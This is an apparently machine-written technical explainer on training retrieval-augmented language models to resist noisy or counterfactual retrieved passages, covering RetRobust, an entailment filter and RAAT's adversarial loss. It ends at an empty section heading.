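# Adversarial training against retrieval noise, and how it changes a model's trust in retrieved evidence

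## Retrieval noise and the two ways to misuse evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched for a question before answering it. Without them, the model can draw only on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which start going out of date when training stops. RAG adds a searchable collection of text that people can correct or replace without retraining the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Commercial chatbots adopted it quickly. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, mention ChatGPT searching Bing and Gemini searching Google. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still gives much the same reason for using RAG, which is to answer factual questions that lie beyond the training data. It lists as drawbacks the need to store the text and the extra processing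 for every question.

The 2020 system had two parts, a retriever and a generator. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk z into a list of numbers d(z), and another turned the question x into a list q(x). The retriever ranked the chunks by how closely the two lists matched,

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ),

and kept the top few. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then took the question joined to one chunk at a time. The probability of an answer y was a weighted sum over the chunks kept:

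p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

Many current systems drop the weighted sum. They put the top passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) uses a typical prompt, with instructions to answer from the passages and to go with the most reliable if they conflict. The weighting of passages now happens entirely inside the network, so further training can improve or worsen it.

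A RAG system therefore has two sources for any answer. Memory (also called parametric knowledge) is what the model can answer from its weights with no passage shown, and context is the set of retrieved passages in its input. The 2020 system already used both. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

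### Gold passages and three kinds of noise

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's open model Llama 2 13B, "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", a question about an American soap opera. The model correctly answered Steve Burton from memory. When they added a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing the character Cooper Barrett, the model answered incorrectly.

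A gold passage for this question contains the correct answer, such as a cast list with Steve Burton beside Jason's name. The Gerhardt passage is a distractor, meaning it is on roughly the right subject but lacks the answer. An irrelevant passage, such as a biography of a Union Army colonel, is about something else altogether, usually because the retriever fetched it for a different question. A counterfactual passage has the right subject but a wrong answer, for example the same cast list with John Wayne's name in place of Burton's. Retrieval noise means any of the last three types. The labels vary between papers, and Yoran and colleagues themselves call the Gerhardt passage "irrelevant context".

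Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, measured how much each kind of noise reduces accuracy. They retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per question and kept only questions with at least two gold passages. The distractor was the highest-ranked passage without the answer, the irrelevant passage was drawn at random from another question's results, and the counterfactual passage was a gold passage with its answer replaced. Every input also included a gold passage. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference, for models with no special training against noise.

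| Model | Gold passage only | With irrelevant passage | With distractor | With counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.6 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 54.6 |

These models are old, and the order of the losses matters more than their sizes. GPT-3.5 lost almost nothing to an irrelevant passage but about six points to a false one, even when the correct information appeared beside it. This seems natural, because an off-topic passage is recognizable from its text, but nothing in a well-made counterfactual passage shows that it is false. The model can detect the falsehood only by comparing the passage with another one or with its own memory.

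### Memory right or wrong, context right or wrong

Whether a bad passage does damage depends on what the model would have answered without it. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by whether the model's memory is right and whether the retrieved context is right. Memory counts as right if the model gives the correct answer often enough when asked several times with no passages. Context counts as right if the retrieved passages contain or directly imply the answer.

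| | Context right | Context wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Both sources give the answer | Over-trust loses the answer |
| **Memory wrong** | Ignoring evidence loses the answer | Neither source gives the answer |

Over-trust means following a wrong passage. This lowers accuracy only when the model's memory has the right answer, because otherwise there was no correct answer to lose. Ignoring evidence means keeping a wrong answer from memory when a passage gives the right one. When neither source has the answer, the best reply is "I don't know". In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train the model against giving even the correct answer in this case, since it could only be a lucky guess.

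Wu and colleagues define the two failures as conditional probabilities. "Context bias" is the chance of a wrong answer when the context is wrong and the model's memory is right, and "prior bias" is the chance of a wrong answer when the context is right and the memory is wrong. They argue that both must be measured, because a model could get a perfect score on a test made only of wrong passages by ignoring every passage. Their own test has 1,294 questions, each with one document that is either true or altered. When only memory was right, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, each model gave the wrong answer from memory about 4% of the time. For these models, in 2024, trusting the document too much was a much more common mistake than trusting it too little.

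That does not settle how much either mistake costs in use, which depends on how many questions fall into each case.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions. The context is right on 80 of them and memory is right on 50, and the two are independent.

| Case | Questions | Always follow context | Always use memory | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
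| Only context right | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only memory right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 50 | 90 |

Blind trust already scores 80, and perfect judgement would add only 10. Now train the model, starting from blind trust, until it resists 8 of the 10 harmful passages. It gains 8 answers. But if the same training makes it reject some of the 40 passages it needed, each of those costs an answer, so the training pays only if it rejects fewer than 8 of the 40, or 20%. In general, resisting a share r of harmful passages while rejecting a share s of needed ones is worthwhile when

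r × (questions where only memory is right) > s × (questions where only context is right).

If retrieval gets worse and the context is right on only 50 questions, there are 25 harmful passages and 25 needed ones. Resisting 80% of the harmful passages saves 20 answers, so the model can reject up to 20 of the needed passages, or 80%, before it does worse than blind trust. A model that resists 80% of harmful passages and rejects half of the needed ones scores 57.5 with this retriever, compared with 50 for blind trust, but 68 with the better retriever, compared with 80 for blind trust. The right level of trust depends on how often retrieval is wrong, and a model trained on one rate of noise may face a different rate in use.

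*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) applies a similar comparison before retrieval. Under its rule, a model searches only when the chance of finding the right passages, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from them, exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory.

Counts from real datasets are less tidy. Sun and colleagues sorted test questions from several datasets for Llama 3 8B, using three Wikipedia passages per question.

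| Dataset | Both right | Only context right | Only memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 442 | 1,887 | 122 | 1,159 |
| TriviaQA | 3,229 | 3,387 | 1,721 | 2,976 |

With these counts and 80% resistance again, the inequality implies that the training stops helping overall on Natural Questions once the model rejects about 5% of the passages it needed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the limit is about 41%. Memory and retrieval are also not independent. If they were, only memory would be right on about 200 questions in Natural Questions. The actual count is 122, presumably because well-known facts are easier both to memorize and to find. Resistance to noise can therefore save fewer answers than the idealized example suggests. "Wrong" context here means passages without the answer, mostly distractors, and an opponent who plants false passages would change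 the counts.

A fairly recent system can also score almost exactly what blind trust in the evidence would produce. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on Wikipedia questions. It answered 73.7% correctly from memory alone and 80.8% with retrieval, close to the 80.9% of questions for which the search systems found all the needed evidence. When its memory was right but the evidence was incomplete, it answered only 9.6% correctly, which Cho and Lee attribute mostly to refusals. On financial, legal and patent documents, it answered around 50% of such questions correctly, so this deference is not a fixed property of the model.

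### Making conflicts by swapping the answer

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the model's memory give different answers. Natural conflicts are hard to collect in bulk, so researchers create them artificially. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method. Software finds questions whose answer is a named entity (a person, date, number, organization or place) and replaces every occurrence of that answer in the gold passage with a different entity. For example, a model asked whom the United States fought in the First World War receives a passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. If the model still answers Germany, the answer came from memory.

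In the main version, the replacement is a random entity of the same type from the same dataset. Human graders found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and identified the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

Longpre and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. With p<sub>o</sub> the share of original answers after the swap and p<sub>s</sub> the share of substitute answers, they defined a memorization ratio:

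M = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>).

The memorization ratio is close to the reverse of context reliance, which is how often a model follows the context when it conflicts with memory. The models of that time relied heavily on memory. A version of Google's T5 trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the answer substituted into the passage much more than half the time, and one trained on news questions returned to the original answer in up to 75% of cases. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Memorization was less common with many passages in the input, but it did not disappear. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports 2–15% memorization even when all the evidence was altered.

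When Longpre and colleagues trained the model on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, its memorization ratio went up. The model had learned from useless passages to disregard passages. They also added passages with swapped answers to the training data, treating the swapped answer as correct. The ratio then fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on development questions whose answers also occurred in the training data. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

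Longpre and colleagues treat "Taiwan" as the right answer, reasoning that facts change and a model should follow the document it is given. Fang and colleagues build their counterfactual passages in nearly the same way, but they keep the original answer as the target and include an intact gold passage. Almost the same altered text can train a model to follow its context or to resist it, depending on which answer the researcher marks as correct, so a high context reliance score can't be judged good or bad without knowing whether the context was right.

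Some alterations are also more believable than others. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of the sedating drug olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, it answered 20 mg, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the true document and 45 mg when given a document altered to say 45 mg, but when the altered document said 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. So a test that uses absurd alterations will make a model look more resistant than a test that uses plausible ones.

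### Exact match and F1

Most of the experiments score short answers automatically. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Longpre and colleagues take the measure from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, published. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

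F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "Steve Burton", the answer "actor Steve Burton" scores 0 on EM. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. *MeeQA* (2023) describes the SQuAD convention of keeping the best score when a question has several acceptable references.

EM is strict and marks some answers wrong only because their wording differs from the reference. A more serious problem is that averaging either measure over a mixed test set doesn't distinguish over-trusting evidence from ignoring it, since both count as wrong answers. A model's score could stay the same while one kind of error became more common and the other less so.

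Even results sorted by case need a control. Yigit-Sert took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory and gave it three false passages for each. GPT-4o then got 42 wrong. It still got 28 wrong when given three passages chosen to be correct, possibly because an automatic search had picked them and some were incomplete. Only the difference of 14 questions can fairly be attributed to the false passages.

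### Training against the worst case

The plainest remedy is noisy training, which means fine-tuning on a fixed mixture of good and bad passages. Adversarial training differs in how it gets the bad examples: it chooses or writes them to be the hardest for the current model. The idea comes from image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. Fang and colleagues trace it to work by Ian Goodfellow and others in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work cites:

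min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ S</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. S is the set of alterations δ the attacker may make. The inner maximization searches S for the alteration that raises the current network's loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. The two steps alternate, so the attack changes as the network improves. Against their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs. A low worst-case loss protects only against alterations inside S.

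For RAG, the alterations are passages. S may be a short list of noise types, as in the method of Fang and colleagues, which trains on whichever type hurts the model's performance most, or it may be anything a second language model can write. The analogy with images is imperfect because changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat leaves the label y correct, but changing a passage may introduce new information that makes y wrong. The formula assumes y is correct whether the changed passage is false or reports something new.

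One way to update the model's weights in the outer step is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model a question with its passages and makes the reference answer more probable, word by word. Yoran and colleagues trained this way on 1,000 Natural Questions examples, giving each a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage with equal probability.

Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same input and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Sun and colleagues use a version called direct preference optimization (DPO). When the model's memory gives the right answer and the retrieved passages do not, they pair the true answer with a wrong one the model gave when shown noisy passages, which directly targets over-trust.

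Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes a baseline that applies GRPO to answers written with retrieved passages. The baseline rewards only the outcome, so the model has to learn by trial and error when to use its memory and when to use the retrieved passages.

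## RetRobust: fine-tuning on a mixture of useful and useless passages

RetRobust, the usual reference point for noisy training, is a model that Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, defines a model as robust if relevant passages improve its answers and irrelevant ones do not make them worse. The second condition is simple to test, because a robust model given an irrelevant passage should score as well as it does from memory alone.

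### What useless passages cost

Yoran and colleagues first tested Llama 2 13B on five sets of questions, without training it. Natural Questions needs only one search per question. 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle need several, and their wording shows the steps ("Where was the place of death of Isabella Of Bourbon's father?"). StrategyQA ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?") and Fermi, a set of estimation problems, require the model to work out the steps itself. For the multi-step questions, the model wrote a follow-up question, received a passage from a Google search of Wikipedia, answered the follow-up, and repeated the process until it reached a final answer.

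The filter in this table is the first remedy tried in the paper. Each dataset has its own scoring rule, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
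| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

Even the top Google result lowered scores on StrategyQA and Fermi. A random passage, which was the top result for some other question, lowered scores on every dataset, by 14 points on average.

Part of this damage came from the prompt, which contained four to six worked examples, each with retrieved passages of mixed quality. When the examples had no passages, adding random passages to the question lowered scores by only about 5 points on average. A few examples with passages were apparently enough to make the model rely more on whatever passages it was given.

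Yoran and colleagues also read 240 cases in which the model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly when given a passage. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the cases with low-ranked passages, but in only 37% of those with random ones. So a useless passage can do harm without supplying a wrong answer to copy. On questions with several steps, it often disrupted the model's plan for reaching an answer. With random passages, the model failed to reach any answer within five steps on 37% of 2WikiMQA questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop, compared with 0.4% with top results.

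### The entailment filter

The filter needs no access to the model's weights. It uses a second, much smaller network (407 million parameters) trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The main model answers each question twice, once with the passage and once without. The smaller network then estimates the probability that the passage supports the first answer to the question. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps that answer, and otherwise it uses the one given without the passage. For a question with several steps, every intermediate answer must meet this threshold.

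The filter protected almost completely against random passages, keeping scores within 0.2 points of those the model got from memory. But while it reduced over-trust, it also discarded useful evidence and lost much of the benefit of retrieval. On 2WikiMQA, the top result added 21 points without the filter and only 7 with it.

The small network gave low scores to many passages that helped the model. On 2WikiMQA, it gave 83% of the questions a probability of support below one third, yet retrieval raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. On Natural Questions, retrieval raised accuracy by 11 points for both low-scoring and high-scoring questions. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 examples from each dataset in which the score was low but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half, the passage did support the answer and the small network had made a mistake. In at least a third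 of the rest, the passage did not directly support the answer. One explanation they offer is that the model had combined the passage with its own memory. A filter that accepts only passages that directly support the answer will discard this kind of help even if it never makes a mistake.

### Building the training data

The alternative was to let the model learn when a passage is useful. For single-step questions, this took only 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, and each of the three kinds of passage was equally likely to appear. The low-ranked passages ranked about ninth in the search results on average. Yoran and colleagues left out any question that a version of GPT-3 could not answer correctly.

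Questions with several steps needed more work because the datasets do not include a chain of follow-up questions. Yoran and colleagues had GPT-3 write the chains without retrieval. 2WikiMQA lists the correct intermediate answers, so they discarded any chain that lacked them. StrategyQA gives only the final answer, so they sampled five chains per question and kept one only if all five reached the correct answer. When they inspected 50 chains from each dataset, about 90% of the StrategyQA chains and over 95% of the 2WikiMQA chains were correct. Each step then became a training example with its own draw of passages, which turned 500 2WikiMQA questions into 1,539 examples and 414 StrategyQA questions into 1,584.

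RetRobust used ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Training each model took at most three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

The training data doesn't label passages as useful or useless. When a passage is useless, the model can lower its loss only by producing the answer from memory, which is harder than reading it from a useful passage. If the answer is in neither the passage nor the model's memory, training rewards guessing. Removing the questions that GPT-3 could not answer reduces this problem, but Llama 2 13B is much smaller and may be unable to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

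### What the mixture added

To isolate the effect of the useless passages, Yoran and colleagues trained two comparison models on the same questions, one without passages and one with only the top results. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Dataset and test passage | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
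| Natural Questions, low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Natural Questions, random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

On average, training on the mixture beat training without passages by 2.7 points when tested with top results, 2.4 with low-ranked passages and 2.4 with random ones. It beat training on top results alone by 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2 points in the same three settings. The useless passages in the training data mattered mostly when the test passages were random, which a working search engine seldom returns. Much of the improvement over the prompted model came from practice at the task. On 2WikiMQA with top results, prompting reached at most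 56.0, while training without passages reached 64.6.

RetRobust meets the second condition. With random passages, it scored 33.8, 41.6 and 69.9 on the three datasets, close to the 34.1, 42.2 and 69.8 scored by a model trained and tested without passages.

When retrieval was good, RetRobust outperformed a prompted model five times its size. On Natural Questions with top results, it scored 45.7, while the best prompted version of Llama 2 70B scored 42.4. With random passages, the larger model did better because it had more knowledge stored in its weights, scoring 38.2 with the entailment filter against RetRobust's 33.8.

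Transfer to new kinds of question was weaker. After training on StrategyQA and 2WikiMQA together, the mixture model scored 64.7 on Bamboogle with top retrieval results. That was ahead of both comparison models but behind the 68.0 that Llama 2 13B reached without fine-tuning, when its prompt contained examples without passages. The recipe has also done little for one newer model, Llama 3 8B. *SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026) reports that this model averaged 55.2 over seven datasets with RetRobust and 55.1 without it.

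### How many distractors, and which ones

The RetRobust experiments fixed the proportions of the mixture. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, varied them. They also made the second condition stricter. If the context c does not contain the answer, a robust model should satisfy

p(a | q, c) = p(a | q),

so that every possible answer a to the question q is exactly as likely as it would be with no context.

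They fine-tuned five open models on about 3,000 examples from each of five datasets. The training passages were either all gold, one fifth distractors or one half distractors. Each distractor was the passage among the top ten search results that overlapped least with the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of the reference answer's words that Llama 2 13B produced. The last column is for a model trained and tested without passages.

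| Dataset | Gold passage, trained on gold only | Gold passage, trained on half distractors | Distractor, trained on gold only | Distractor, trained on half distractors | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (general knowledge) | 80.0 | 76.8 | 15.9 | 43.1 | 49.9 |
| ePQA (Amazon products) | 81.3 | 79.1 | 44.7 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| SciQ (science) | 76.3 | 84.0 | 38.5 | 53.6 | 60.3 |
| TopioCQA (conversations) | 69.9 | 69.0 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 44.6 |
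| Musique (several steps) | 46.8 | 52.3 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 18.8 |

Before any fine-tuning, this model scored 41.2 on AmbigQA when given a distractor. Fine-tuning on gold passages alone cut that to 15.9. Every passage in the training data held the answer, so the model learned to take an answer from whatever passage it was given. This over-trust came from the training data, and adding distractors mostly removed it. Making a fifth of the passages distractors was enough to raise this model's AmbigQA score to 43.3, but Vicuna 13B, another open model, reached only 31.6 with a fifth and needed half to reach 44.1.

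The distractors had little consistent effect on the use of gold passages. With 200 test questions per dataset, differences of three or four points may well be due to chance. Shen and colleagues conclude that a separate step for judging relevance, such as the entailment filter, can be unnecessary. They also describe the fine-tuned models as nearly unaffected by distractors on the easier datasets. That is true of the product questions here, but on AmbigQA and SciQ this model still scored about seven points lower than it did without passages.

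Training on harder distractors seems to make a model more resistant to useless passages. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, asked a model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage lacked the answer, and scored each useless passage by how likely the model was to answer anyway. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 Natural Questions examples with five passages each, taken either from ordinary search results or from the highest-scoring distractors. Training on the hard distractors instead of search results raised accuracy from 21.0% to 32.0% when no passage in the test input contained the answer, and lowered it slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8%, when one did. The difficulty of the distractors may not fully explain these differences, because the hard training set also deliberately left out the relevant passage in half of its examples, while the ordinary set lacked it only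 when the search had failed.

### The argument that ordinary fine-tuning is not enough

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, dispute this optimism. Attention, the operation these networks use to relate words, compares them in pairs, but relevance can depend on three or more words at once. To see that "exhausted" answers a question about how Bob feels, a model must connect the word to Bob and connect both to the question. They prove that a single attention layer cannot do this in general if it is too small for the length of its input. For several layers, they rely on a conjecture from earlier work. They infer that small retrievers and filters will always let some noise through, so the large model must filter out the rest.

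Their second argument is about fine-tuning itself. Attention gives each pair of words i and j a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Fine-tuning adds a term to the score:

score(i, j) = x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> W x<sub>j</sub> + x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> ΔW x<sub>j</sub>,

where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the lists of numbers that represent the words, W holds the original weights and ΔW is the learned change. To suppress noise, the added term must be far lower for noise words than for relevant ones. To preserve the balance the model already strikes among the relevant words, it must be nearly the same for all of them. If their weights are to stay within a fraction ε of the ideal, the added terms can differ by no more than about ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.05 for an error of 5%. Now take one noise word and two relevant words that start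 with equal scores. Cutting the noise word's weight from a third to 1% takes a gap of about 3.9. A single linear change has to produce that large gap and the tiny spread together.

This shows what ideal filtering would require, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning could come close, or that a model could answer correctly after its balance of attention changes. Against the second possibility, Liu and colleagues argue that filtering and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity. They take this from a general theoretical result and do not measure it in RAG.

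Their remedy is to pass the added term through a curve before it joins the score:

g(x) = max(ξ tanh x, x) if x ≥ 0, and min(ξ tanh x, x) if x < 0.

The curve is steep near zero and flattens close to ξ, a chosen constant. With ξ = 5, added terms of 2 and 3 for two relevant words become almost equal, at 4.82 and 4.98, while −2 for a noise word becomes −4.82.

The paper tests the new method on Llama 3.1 8B with five datasets, mixing the gold documents with three distractors. The untrained model averaged 50.2, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning 72.0, and the new method 74.2. When the top five search results replaced this mixture, the averages were 24.7, 40.7 and 42.9. Ordinary fine-tuning thus produced about nine tenths of the improvement in both tests, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it is often ineffective. It is unclear how much of that gain came from resistance to noise, because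 no comparison model was trained on gold documents alone. The position of the question also matters. The model processes each word using only the words before it, so a question placed after the documents can't affect how the model processes them. Moving the question to the front raised the untrained model's score on Natural Questions from 46.7 to 52.4.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence against supervised fine-tuning in *Lost in the Noise*. They fine-tuned reasoning models on a broad set of noisy tasks. Qwen3-4B's average score on eleven tests with random documents in the input then fell from 35.7 to 21.2. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Their main comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on the same tasks without noise, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the noise, may have caused the drop.

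### Passages that give a wrong answer

Yoran et al., Shen et al. and Liu et al. all took their noise from search results. None tested passages deliberately written to be false, so their results only cover distraction by retrieved passages.

The difference matters for both remedies that Yoran and colleagues tried. Given the altered cast list with John Wayne in Steve Burton's place, a perfect entailment filter would accept "John Wayne" because the passage supports that answer. The training mixture has a similar gap. Most of its useless passages don't answer the question, so a model can do well by learning to recognize whether a passage answers it, without learning to judge whether the answer is true. Some of the distractors that Amiraz and colleagues generated are closer to deceptive because they mention a wrong answer, but they present it as hypothetical, uncertain or mistaken. A counterfactual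 passage states a wrong answer as fact, and training on the RetRobust mixture does little to teach a model to doubt such a passage.

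## RAAT: training on whichever noise hurts most

Retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), which Fang and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2024, adds counterfactual passages to the training data. At each step, it measures how badly the current model handles each kind of noise and trains it on the kind it handles worst, so the proportions aren't fixed in advance. Fang and colleagues argue that the results of other noisy training methods, including RetRobust, depend heavily on the mixture of noise. With the wrong types or amounts, a model can fit the noise it has seen and do worse elsewhere, so researchers have to experiment with the proportions.

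### Four versions of each question

Each training question appears in four versions:

- the gold passage alone
- the gold passage and an irrelevant passage
- the gold passage and a distractor
- the gold passage and a counterfactual passage

For the question about Jason on *General Hospital*, the last version would contain one passage naming Steve Burton and another naming John Wayne. The target answer is Steve Burton in all four versions.

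In the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, these four versions make up the set S of possible alterations. RAAT tries all four, so it always finds the worst one, whereas an attack on an image has to search an enormous set and may miss it. The drawback is that S is tiny. The dataset offers several noisy passages of each type, but Fang and colleagues explain in the notes to their code that they fixed one selection in advance so that others could reproduce their results. RAAT therefore adapts which version the model learns from, but the passages stay the same throughout training.

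For each version, the program computes a generation loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer:

L = −(1/|y|) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(y<sub>t</sub> | x′, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>).

Here x′ is the question with its passages, y is the correct answer, and y<sub>t</sub> is its t-th token (a word or part of a word). Dividing by the number of tokens |y| keeps a long answer from counting as harder just because it is long.

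### From four losses to one update

Suppose the four losses for one question are as follows. The last column shows each loss converted to the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives each token of the correct answer.

| Version | Loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 0.4 | 67% |
| With irrelevant passage | 0.5 | 61% |
| With distractor | 0.9 | 41% |
| With counterfactual passage | 1.2 | 30% |

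The largest loss, 1.2, drives the update. To stop the model from specializing in one kind of noise, Fang and colleagues add a penalty for the gap between the largest and smallest losses:

L<sub>ada</sub> = L<sub>max</sub> + 0.1 × (L<sub>max</sub> − L<sub>min</sub>)².

The gap is 0.8 and its square is 0.64, so the penalty is 0.064 and the adversarial loss is 1.264.

RAAT also trains the model to recognize noise. An extra layer on top of the network guesses which of the four versions it has received, and a classification loss L<sub>cls</sub> measures how little probability it gives to the right label. The total is

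L<sub>RAAT</sub> = 2 × L<sub>ada</sub> + 1 × L<sub>cls</sub>,

which here comes to 2.528 plus the classification loss. A classifier that gave each label a probability of 25% would have a loss of about 1.39 on each version.

RAAT computes the classification loss for all four versions, so each affects the model at every update. The answer-writing part of the loss uses only the hardest version and, through the penalty, the easiest.

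RAAT training covered 4,500 questions twice, with one update per question, for 9,000 updates. Fang and colleagues counted which version of the question had the largest loss at each update. It was usually the one with a distractor or a counterfactual passage, the two types of noise that had also hurt models without RAAT training the most.

### A side effect of the gap penalty

The effect of the penalty on each version follows from differentiating the adversarial loss:

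∂L<sub>ada</sub>/∂L<sub>max</sub> = 1 + 0.2 × (L<sub>max</sub> − L<sub>min</sub>)

∂L<sub>ada</sub>/∂L<sub>min</sub> = −0.2 × (L<sub>max</sub> − L<sub>min</sub>).

With a gap of 0.8, the largest loss has a weight of 1.16, the smallest has a weight of −0.16, and the two in between have no weight. Because the smallest loss has a negative weight, training can reduce the total by making the model worse at the easiest version, which will often be the gold passage alone. If the loss on that version rose from 0.4 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the penalty would fall from 0.064 to 0.049, even though the model had not improved on any version.

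This follows from the formula and is not a finding of the paper. A programmer can prevent it by stopping the gradient, which means treating the smallest loss as a constant when computing the update. The paper's equations do not include this step, and the notes that Fang and colleagues published with the code do not mention it. With the gradient stopped, the penalty would make the update larger for questions with a wide gap but would not change its direction.

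Even without that step, the harm is probably small. The two versions share a question, a gold passage and an answer, so a change that helps with one will usually help with the other. Let g<sub>max</sub> and g<sub>min</sub> be the gradients of the two losses, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to move to increase each loss fastest. After a small update of size η, the smallest loss changes by about

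−η × (1.16 g<sub>max</sub> · g<sub>min</sub> − 0.16 |g<sub>min</sub>|²).

If the gradients are equally long, this makes the easy version worse only when the cosine of the angle between them is below 0.16/1.16, or about 0.14. The gradients would have to be nearly perpendicular or point in opposing directions. The risk grows with the gap, so at a gap of 3, where the weights are 1.6 and −0.6, the threshold rises to 0.375.

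A different penalty with the same aim mostly avoids the problem. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compare RAAT with a method they call IRM (invariant risk minimization), which sums the losses for all the kinds of input and adds β times their variance. For the four losses above, the weight on the gold-only version would be 1 − 0.175β, which stays positive while β is below about 5.7. Each loss starts with a weight of 1, which the variance term then adjusts. In RAAT, the smallest loss enters only through the penalty, so nothing offsets its negative weight.

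### RAG-Bench

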